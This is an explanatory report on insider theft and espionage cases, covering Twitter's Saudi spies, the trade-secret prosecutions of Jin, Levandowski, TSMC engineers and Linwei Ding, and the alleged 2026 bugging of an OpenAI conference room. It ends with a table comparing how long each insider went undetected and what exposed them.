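At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross aid worker in Saudi Arabia who had mocked the government on a satirical Twitter account. She said the authorities had detained him because of the account, held him in solitary confinement, and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He had been hospitalized with life-threatening injuries and had since disappeared.

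Her testimony shows how much anonymity could matter to a Saudi user, but it is weaker evidence of what Abouammo caused. Prosecutors proved that he looked up two accounts, @mujtahidd and @HSANATT, and the Ninth Circuit's opinion does not say that he looked up her brother. The Saudi government might have learned her brother's name through someone else at Twitter or in some other way.

Omar Abdulaziz, another Saudi dissident, sued Twitter in 2019. He alleged that the company had negligently failed to stop Saudi agents on its staff from accessing his account, and that the kingdom had used what they found to harass him. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024) reported that a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled in November 2024 that he had sued too late. California allows two years for such a claim, and the majority held that he had reason to discover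 the problem by 2016. The panel did not decide whether Twitter had been negligent or whether the harm he described had happened.

This deadline is hard for an insider's victims to meet. A user sees nothing unusual on his screen when an employee reads his details, so he depends on the company to tell him. Twitter questioned Alzabarah in December 2015, but The New York Times did not report on the affair until October 2018, and criminal charges came a year after that.

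### Peiter Zatko's allegations

Two weeks after the verdict, The Washington Post reported that Peiter Zatko had filed a whistleblower complaint against Twitter with federal regulators and the Justice Department. Zatko, a well-known hacker, had run the company's security from November 2020 until it dismissed him in January 2022. He alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that insider threats were "virtually unmonitored". He also alleged that all engineers could enter the systems that ran the service, and that nobody logged what they did there.

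Zatko also alleged that Twitter had knowingly let foreign governments place agents on its payroll. In the best-known example, he claimed that India had forced the company to hire an Indian government agent, who would have had access to a lot of sensitive data.

Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. Zatko said Twitter had fired him for raising these problems with executives and the board. Both sides had an obvious interest in their version. No public evidence appears to have confirmed the claim about an Indian agent. The Saudi case makes the claim easier to believe but does not confirm it.

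Abouammo asked for a new trial based on Zatko's complaint. His lawyers argued that Twitter was so careless with user data that it could hardly call the data confidential property, and that the complaint cast doubt on the access logs. Judge Chen rejected both arguments. He reasoned that an employee still has a duty to protect data when his employer guards it badly. The complaint did not mention Guano, and prosecutors persuaded him that missing logs in the production environment did not mean that Profile Viewer's logs were missing or wrong. Zatko had also joined Twitter more than five years after Abouammo left.

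The same distinction may explain why Wu wrote that Twitter had restricted access after 2015 while Zatko said half the staff had it. Wu may have meant tools such as Profile Viewer, and Zatko the systems underneath them. If so, Twitter had fixed the problem for people in Abouammo's job but left much of it in place for engineers like Alzabarah. Chen did not have to decide whether Zatko was right about the whole company, but he wrote that it was no secret that some employees, including Abouammo, had more access to user data than their jobs required.

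## Engineers who took trade secrets: Motorola, Waymo, TSMC and Google

Engineers at technology companies have taken chip designs, source code and technical manuals, usually to start a rival firm or to join one. US prosecutors bring such cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which defines two offences. Much of the case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, depended on the difference between them. A jury convicted him of both offences in January 2026, and the judge acquitted him of the more serious one in August.

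### The two offences

To convict someone of theft of trade secrets, the ordinary offence, prosecutors must prove that the information was a valuable and reasonably protected secret, that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit from it, and that he knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Taking or copying the information is enough, even if he never uses or sells it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

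Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. They do not have to prove harm to the secret's owner. A private company in Shanghai is not part of the Chinese government merely because it is Chinese, so an engineer who steals designs for such a company commits only the lesser offence unless he knew or intended that the state would benefit.

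Economic espionage does not require any contact with a foreign intelligence service. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the charge before trial because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, Courthouse News reported, because the law does not require a government to have been involved. Prosecutors still had to prove Ding's intent.

### An airport search, a stray email and a monitoring alert

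Hanjuan Jin, a US citizen born in China, was a software engineer at Motorola near Chicago. During a long medical leave she worked in Beijing for Sun Kaisens, which developed communications systems for the Chinese military. She returned to Motorola in February 2007 and within days downloaded hundreds of technical documents. On 28 February, customs officers at O'Hare airport searched her as she was about to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. They found more than 1,000 Motorola documents and about $30,000 in cash, of which she had declared $10,000. In 2012 a judge convicted her of three counts of stealing trade secrets, acquitted her of three counts of economic espionage, and sentenced her to four years in prison.

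Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck firm, which Uber bought that August. Google's project became the company Waymo in December. That month, a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board for lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with laser pulses. Waymo thought the board looked strikingly like its own. It sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that forensic work also showed Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files a few weeks before he resigned. Uber settled a year later by giving Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares, though it denied having used Waymo's secrets.

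A grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to one. The court sentenced him in August 2020 to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and restitution of $756,499.22, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his prison term, but the pardon did not declare him innocent.

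TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in August 2025 that its own routine checks had detected unauthorised activity. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three engineers that month. They accused Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, of getting two former colleagues to give him details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process, called 2-nanometre. They said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win orders from TSMC. The prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years, and in December they charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed an employee and had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

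The prosecutors dated the conduct from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, so even if monitoring caught it, that may have taken nearly two years. They brought some of the charges under Taiwan's National Security Act, which covers taking listed core technologies for use abroad. Under that act, prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government stood to gain, so they can treat such a theft as a security offence more easily than under the American law.

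### Ding's three jobs

Google hired Ding in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. These centres contain thousands of linked chips that train large AI models. Some are graphics processing units (GPUs) bought from another company, and others are Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs). Ding's job was to make the GPUs run efficiently, which entitled him to see confidential material on the chips, the machines and the software that coordinated them. He took technical information on how to build and run such a system, not the weights of any AI model.

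The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced earlier charges, alleges that Ding moved confidential information from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network and logged employees' activity. Before moving the information, Ding copied it into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as new documents, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

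Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He spent the following winter in China, from late October to late March, and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 its chief executive told investors that Ding was the chief technology officer.

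By the end of May Ding had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan planned to sell software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips, much like the software he worked on at Google. It won a place in MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and advises startups, and on 24 November he presented it to investors in Beijing. A few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform with the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

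In early December, while Ding was still in China, his access badge was scanned at his Google building in California on three days. A colleague later admitted scanning it at his request. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identified the colleague as one of Ding's former interns. Google compared badge scans with log-in locations and flagged anyone who appeared to be in two places, so the scans should have made Ding more conspicuous if he was also logging in from China on those days. Prosecutors did not say whether the system flagged him.

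### Three weeks in December 2023

Google first caught Ding over a smaller transfer. On about 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded additional files to a second personal account. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the Google information in his possession, but did not mention the earlier uploads or his two companies.

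On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented to investors. It then cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was about nineteen months old. Google collected his laptop on 4 January, and the FBI searched his home two days later. Agents arrested him in March 2024.

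Google had logged the earlier uploads, so the search it ran on 29 December would presumably have found the same thing on 8 December. The delay mattered because Ding took more files after the interview. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after the interview. He was also unlikely to give a reliable sworn account of what else he had taken, since he had just uploaded company files from abroad without permission.

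### How much he took

News reports and official statements give very different totals, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he transferred in 2022 and 2023, by the government's later count |
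| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential material containing trade secrets, as described after the verdict |

The most complete count of what left Google is 1,255, which appears alongside the figure of 105 documents in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The 2,000 pages are probably those 105 documents, at about twenty pages each, although the Justice Department did not say so. The figure of 500 is out of date, but Mint repeated it in September 2026 as evidence from the trial. Bloomberg Government reported "thousands" of copied documents, which fits the number of pages better than the number of documents.

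The charges rested on only the 105 documents. Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories, from the internal design of the TPU to the software on Google's network cards. They charged each category once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage, for a total of fourteen counts.

### The trial

The defence told the jury that Ding had broken company rules but not the law. "You can be a bad employee," his lawyer Lora Krsulich said in her opening statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence argued that many of the documents were not trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them and the company labelled confidential material inconsistently.

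Prosecutors had described much tighter control in the indictment, where they said Google restricted the seven categories to employees whose duties related to them. The two accounts may concern partly different documents, since the defence was describing many of the files Ding copied and prosecutors were describing only the ones they charged. The law also requires reasonable measures to keep information secret, and a company can share a design with all its engineers while keeping it from Amazon and Microsoft. But if the defence's number was right, need-to-know restrictions did little to protect those files.

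Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. He had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That would be no defence to theft if he meant to profit from them, though it would be relevant to how much harm he did. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts after deliberating for three hours.

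In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the economic espionage counts for a later decision.

### The acquittal on economic espionage

Chhabria had doubted those counts for more than a year. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That June he called it dubious that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported. He still let the counts go to trial. At that stage a judge takes the accusations as true and decides only whether they describe the crime.

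On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven, mainly because of timing. The jury had heard that Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese government came from the following autumn. In November 2023 Ding circulated slides that cited Chinese national policies on AI. Around December he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which rewards people for bringing expertise to China, and promised to help the country match international levels of computing power. A Zhisuan memo that month listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

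Casey Boome, for the government, argued that a jury could infer from what Ding eventually did that he had the plan as far back as May 2022. Judge Chhabria called this "too great a leap". Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding, by then clearly interested in state customers, downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the files and that moving them to another device was not a new theft. He added that the government had never presented the download to the jury as one, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

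The indictment supports the judge on the last point. None of the fourteen counts covers dates after 17 April 2023, and all the government-related evidence comes from later. Fondo said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences, but changing their theory that late might have raised other objections.

Chhabria also found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding had intended to give it trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). This part of the reasoning is less convincing, though the point about timing does not depend on it. A government that buys a powerful AI computer benefits from it even if the seller only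 wants the money, and the law also covers a thief who merely knows that the state will benefit.

Judges rarely overrule a jury in this way. Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). After the January verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counterintelligence official, had said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors had not needed to prove that Ding acted for the Chinese government, and nothing in Chhabria's published reasoning supports the claim.

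### Jin, Ding and proof of benefit

Jin had closer links to the Chinese state than Ding. Sun Kaisens did work for the Chinese military, and customs officers found Chinese military documents in her luggage. But the Motorola papers concerned iDEN, an ageing mobile phone system with a walkie-talkie function, and the evidence did not adequately connect them with her military work. Judge Rubén Castillo therefore found that prosecutors had not proved she intended or knew that taking them would benefit China. The designs Ding stole were closely related to what he later offered to state customers, but prosecutors could not show that he had those customers in mind when he took the designs.

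Castillo tried Jin without a jury, so the acquittal was final. Chhabria, by contrast, set aside a jury's verdict, which an appeals court can restore without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors face a demanding standard on appeal. However, the appeals court would decide whether any reasonable jury could have convicted Ding on the evidence, and all twelve jurors voted to convict him.

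State-owned defendants can also be acquitted. In 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage, conspiracy to commit it, and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Her one-page order gave no substantive reasons, according to the Daily Journal. But in 2009 a judge convicted Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, of economic espionage. Investigators had found letters in which Chinese officials asked Chung for specific technical information, but no comparable evidence has emerged about Ding.

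FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher enforcement against China, acknowledged that prosecutors win such cases less often than similar ones because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove. It suggested in February that Ding's conviction might be a turning point. After the acquittal, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof. An engineer with vague plans and no customers leaves little evidence that he meant to benefit anyone but himself.

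### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They said he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan no longer existed and that no technology company would trust him again.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was only zero to six months, NDTV Profit reported. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the value of the loss, so the low range suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to him. Chhabria nevertheless said that a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow". He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", although his August ruling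 had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026). The descriptions may differ because Ding copied files methodically but was inept at building a business with them.

Ding's sentence, a day short of a year, may help him resist deportation. He is a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, and immigration law treats a theft that brings a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to resist. He could still face removal on other grounds. The court also ordered him to pay Google about $189,000. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Mint and NDTV Profit, which both relied on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, give $25,000.

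Ding received a shorter sentence than Jin (four years) or Levandowski (18 months), and a far shorter one than Peter Williams, who got 87 months for selling his employer's exploits. Williams admitted causing $35 million in losses and had actually delivered the exploits to a buyer.

The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the economic espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding has appealed his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Until an appeals court rules, he stands convicted on seven counts and acquitted on seven.

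On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had first used the act eight months earlier, in February, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The targets in February included Operation Zero, the Russian exploit broker linked to the Williams case.

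Sanctions of this kind do not require a trial or proof that a foreign government benefited. The State Department said that Ding had stolen the secrets to benefit himself and technology companies based in China, according to Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026). This matches what Chhabria let stand. The act covers only thefts since 5 January 2023, so the first seven months of Ding's uploads fall outside it.

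The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reported that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning. In the indictment, prosecutors had described a November 2023 agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both statements could be true if the parties signed the agreement but the affiliate never paid. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

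## The recording device at OpenAI, 2026

Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices in September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, the charge they brought against the Twitter employees.

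### The room and the recorder

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. He worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team.

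The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Only they and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend those meetings.

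The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI called it "sophisticated" and said it had advanced encryption and was designed to evade detection. The parts were cheap, so any sophistication must have been in the software and the hiding place.

### How investigators reached Alfozan

The conference room had no camera in September. Cameras elsewhere in the offices filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him on 5 October as he came in and looked behind the television. Around the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar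 recorder.

The complaint also relies on two sets of typed questions. Before 28 September, Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, calendars and where senior leaders and outside partners met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone asked a chatbot about building, testing and concealing an audio recorder, using an account associated with his wife that shared several identifiers with his own. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, some of these prompts referred to the unique hardware address of the recorder OpenAI later found. If so, they tie the account closely to the device, but they do not show who typed them.

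OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. It has not explained what the models did, and it did not answer the Los Angeles Times's request for more information. A model could well have helped search records or read the recorder's software. But OpenAI sells these models, and much of the evidence made public so far is camera footage and the contents of a bag. The complaint doesn't name the chatbot, so it is unclear whether OpenAI itself held the prompts.

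On 8 October prosecutors asked the court to seal the case, arguing that Alfozan might flee if he learned of it. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Alzabarah, by contrast, had flown home the day after Twitter suspended him.

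### A check behind the television

A routine check of the room turned up the recorder, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of the Financial Times' reporting. Software that monitors a company's network would probably have missed it, because nobody has to log in to overhear a conversation, and a recorder that draws power from a television and saves sound on its own card doesn't need to connect to the company's computers. Prosecutors say they found the recordings on Alfozan's personal computer and that he seems to have uploaded some of them to Dropbox, an online storage service. If he did this from home, the upload would also have bypassed OpenAI's network.

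The board could also use Wi-Fi, and some of the chatbot prompts were about wireless connections and remote listening. A recorder that joined the office network might have shown up as an unfamiliar device, but no public information indicates that this one did.

OpenAI presumably had a record of the questions to the productivity tool before anyone looked behind the television. Most would have been hard to recognise as a warning, because questions about meeting rooms are routine in any office, unlike Hanssen's searches for his dead drops.

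A physical check also finds only what is in the room at the time, so an insider who plants a recorder each morning and collects it each evening may escape detection for weeks. OpenAI has not said how often it checked its conference rooms.

### Two days or three weeks

The complaint implied that the recorder had been in place for about two days, and OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. But on 23 November prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Antena 3 reported more than 160 hours of recordings in total and said he had recorded the meetings over three weeks.

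The recorder could not have captured all this audio after 28 September, because even running without a break until the end of 30 September, it would have recorded at most 72 hours. The simplest explanation is that 28 September was only the last time someone put a recorder in the room. Repeatedly planting and collecting a recorder would have required many visits, which would fit the many sightings of Alfozan nearby. He could also have used the second recorder or a phone for some of the recordings. OpenAI's estimate concerned one device, and prosecutors disclosed the audio files only in November.

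The chatbot prompts don't fully fit this explanation. They began on 24 September and included a request about building a continuous audio recorder, though by the later account he had already been recording for some time. He may have been improving an earlier version, since he also asked about better sound and encryption, but no public document shows whether he was.

It is also unclear how much of the 160 hours of audio came from OpenAI. Prosecutors later counted 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices but said that only dozens captured meetings at the company. If the September dates are right, OpenAI found the recorder two days after it was last installed and perhaps three weeks after the first recording.

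### What OpenAI said about its models

In October, about two weeks into its investigation, OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin summarized this as saying that none of these had been taken, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

Prosecutors' later allegations concern other kinds of information, so they do not contradict the statement. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone held a photograph of what appears to be a term sheet, a summary of a proposed deal, for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. The document was marked confidential. They also say many of the recorded conversations concerned "what may be trade secrets".

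A recording of a meeting can reveal how well an unreleased model works, what the company plans to build and which partners it is negotiating with, although it cannot give anyone a copy of a trained model. A rival or a foreign government might pay a lot for this information, and a company that guarded only its computer files would not notice the leak.

### Saudi contacts and the defence's answer

In the November filing, prosecutors said that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings. According to Antena 3, they included Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Alswaha's ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, and he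 allegedly tried to find out what colleagues had written about the meeting. At least one of the recordings was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of an unnamed foreign government.

Many of these contacts could be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was well known among Saudis in Silicon Valley. He was also a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and in September he hosted a round table in San Francisco that Alswaha attended. He had talked openly on a podcast about gaining experience in the United States before going home. Someone in his position would probably have had Saudi officials among his phone contacts whether or not he was recording anyone. The questions about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry are harder to explain as networking, though an employee who hoped to work on Saudi business might also have asked them.

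Prosecutors also pointed to the departure of Alfozan's family. His wife and infant son left the country the day after his arrest, with business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, replied that Alfozan had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reported that the couple had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. Pernik was counting from 28 September. If the recordings began early that month, Alfozan may have bought the tickets after they began, although the family could still have been travelling for his paternity leave.

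His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They have described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Pernik's first statement in October had a different emphasis, leaving open who was responsible for the device.

A tinkerer might buy a $24 circuit board, but prosecutors say he transcribed some of the recordings with AI, sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their contents, and had not attended many of the meetings. If this is true, he was interested in what people said as well as whether the recorder worked, though he could still have been satisfying his own curiosity. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that he gave a recording to anyone or that the Saudi government directed him.

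### The charge and his release

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for interception of oral communications, not for theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The offence carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It also covers attempts, so prosecutors could bring the original charge without any recovered audio. They don't have to prove who was meant to benefit, and curiosity would not be a defence.

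Todd Blanche, the attorney general, called the case an alleged attempt "to steal sensitive communications" and a threat to national security. The Justice Department linked the prosecution to a presidential memorandum on protecting American work on superintelligence, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Pernik objected that people were focusing mostly on his client's nationality. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026).

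On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan, who had offered about $1 million as security. Tse asked whether the Saudi government would reimburse him if he fled. At a hearing in November, Judge Vince Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Chhabria had acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage largely because of timing. Timing would be less of a problem in Alfozan's case because the alleged Saudi contacts overlap with the recordings. Prosecutors would still need evidence that Alfozan meant to help the Saudi government or was acting for it.

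In the week before the next bail hearing, they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the hearing on 24 November, the prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on the defendant's computer. The two statements are compatible, because having such material does not by itself prove theft under the trade-secrets law.

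Tse ordered Alfozan's release. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He set bond at $1 million, with Alfozan to pay half and three friends to guarantee the rest. Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in Northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees or see company information beyond what his defence is allowed to use, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). His lawyers plan to ask for a later trial date, and prosecutors say they are still investigating.

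## How long detection took and what exposed each insider

Detection took from under a month to about forty years in the main cases, which the table lists from longest to shortest. The table also gives the earliest warning sign that somebody noticed or a system logged, according to published accounts. Rows with an asterisk are based on prosecutors' accusations.

| Insider | First harmful act | First warning sign on record | Identified | Lag | What exposed the person |
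|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocha | 1981 or earlier | None known | By December 2023 | About 40 years | Unclear |
| Hanssen | November 1979 | August 1990: a relative's report about cash | Late 2000 | 21 years | Source on the other side: a Russian file |
| Martin | 1990s | None known | August 2016 | About 20 years | Outside warning: Kaspersky |
| Montes | 1985 | June 1986: a false claim to a degree | September 2000 | About 15 years | Clues about an unnamed agent, matched to her travel |
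| Ames | April 1985 | July 1985: unreported meetings with a Soviet official | October 1992 | 7½ years | Colleague's report on his spending, then bank records |
| Abouammo | December 2014 | December 2014: repeated look-ups in the logs | By October 2018 | Up to 4 years | Unclear |
| Williams | April 2022 | 2024: a broker had his employer's product | By October 2025 | Up to 3½ years | Unclear |
| TSMC engineers* | Second half of 2023 | None known | By August 2025 | Up to 2 years | Employer's monitoring |
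| Ding | May 2022 | May 2022: uploads in the logs | December 2023 | 19 months | Employer's monitoring, which caught a later upload |
| Teixeira | February 2022 | September 2022: notes in his pocket | April 2023 | 14 months | Publication |
| Levandowski | About December 2015 | None known | About December 2016 | About a year | Chance: a misdirected email |
| Snowden | July 2012 | 2012: a colleague's question about his drive | June 2013 | 11 months | Publication |
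| Schulte | April 2016 | April 2016: misuse of administrator rights | March 2017 | 11 months | Publication |
| Alzabarah* | May 2015 | May 2015: look-ups in the logs | Late 2015 | 6 months | Outside warning, reportedly from the FBI |
| Manning | January 2010 | December 2009: a violent outburst | May 2010 | 4 months | Acquaintance |
| Alfozan* | September 2026 | September 2026: questions about meeting rooms | October 2026 | Up to 5 weeks | Employer's check of the room |
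| Jin | February 2007 | None known | February 2007 | Under a month | Customs search |

Nghia Pho, who took NSA files home, does not appear because it is unclear when investigators identified him.

### What raised the alarm

Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, whose files became public, went undetected for between four and fourteen months. Ames, Hanssen and Montes, who spied for foreign governments, went undetected for between seven and a half and 21 years. An agency can learn of a leak when its files are published, but a foreign intelligence service tries to hide that it has them. Harold Martin kept files for about twenty years and, as far as prosecutors alleged, gave them to nobody, so there was nothing outside his home for anyone to notice.

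Publication reveals that material was taken more reliably than it reveals who took it. WikiLeaks had been publishing Manning's files for about three months when an acquaintance reported her, and the US government has never publicly said who supplied the Shadow Brokers. The CIA took nearly eleven months to notice Schulte's theft, but then had an obvious suspect. In the Ames case, the agency suspected a problem within weeks but then took more than seven years to identify him as the suspect.

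The employer's own checks gave the first sign of a problem in only three of the 17 rows, TSMC, Google and OpenAI. All three are technology companies, and they made these discoveries in 2023 or later. Google still missed Ding's main uploads for a year and a half, and OpenAI found a recorder by looking behind a television.

None of the government cases began with an alert from a monitoring system, but this is weaker evidence against monitoring than it seems, because the agencies mostly had no working system that could have raised one. Ames carried paper out in bags, the CIA's development network had no user monitoring, and the FBI logged Hanssen's searches without reading the logs.

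In 12 of the 17 rows, there was a warning sign before the insider was identified. A person noticed it in eight of those rows, and in the other four it was recorded in a log. However, investigators picked out these signs afterwards, when they knew whom they were looking for. Many loyal employees also exaggerate a degree or lose their temper, and nobody has counted how many did so in the same offices.

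### A wider sample

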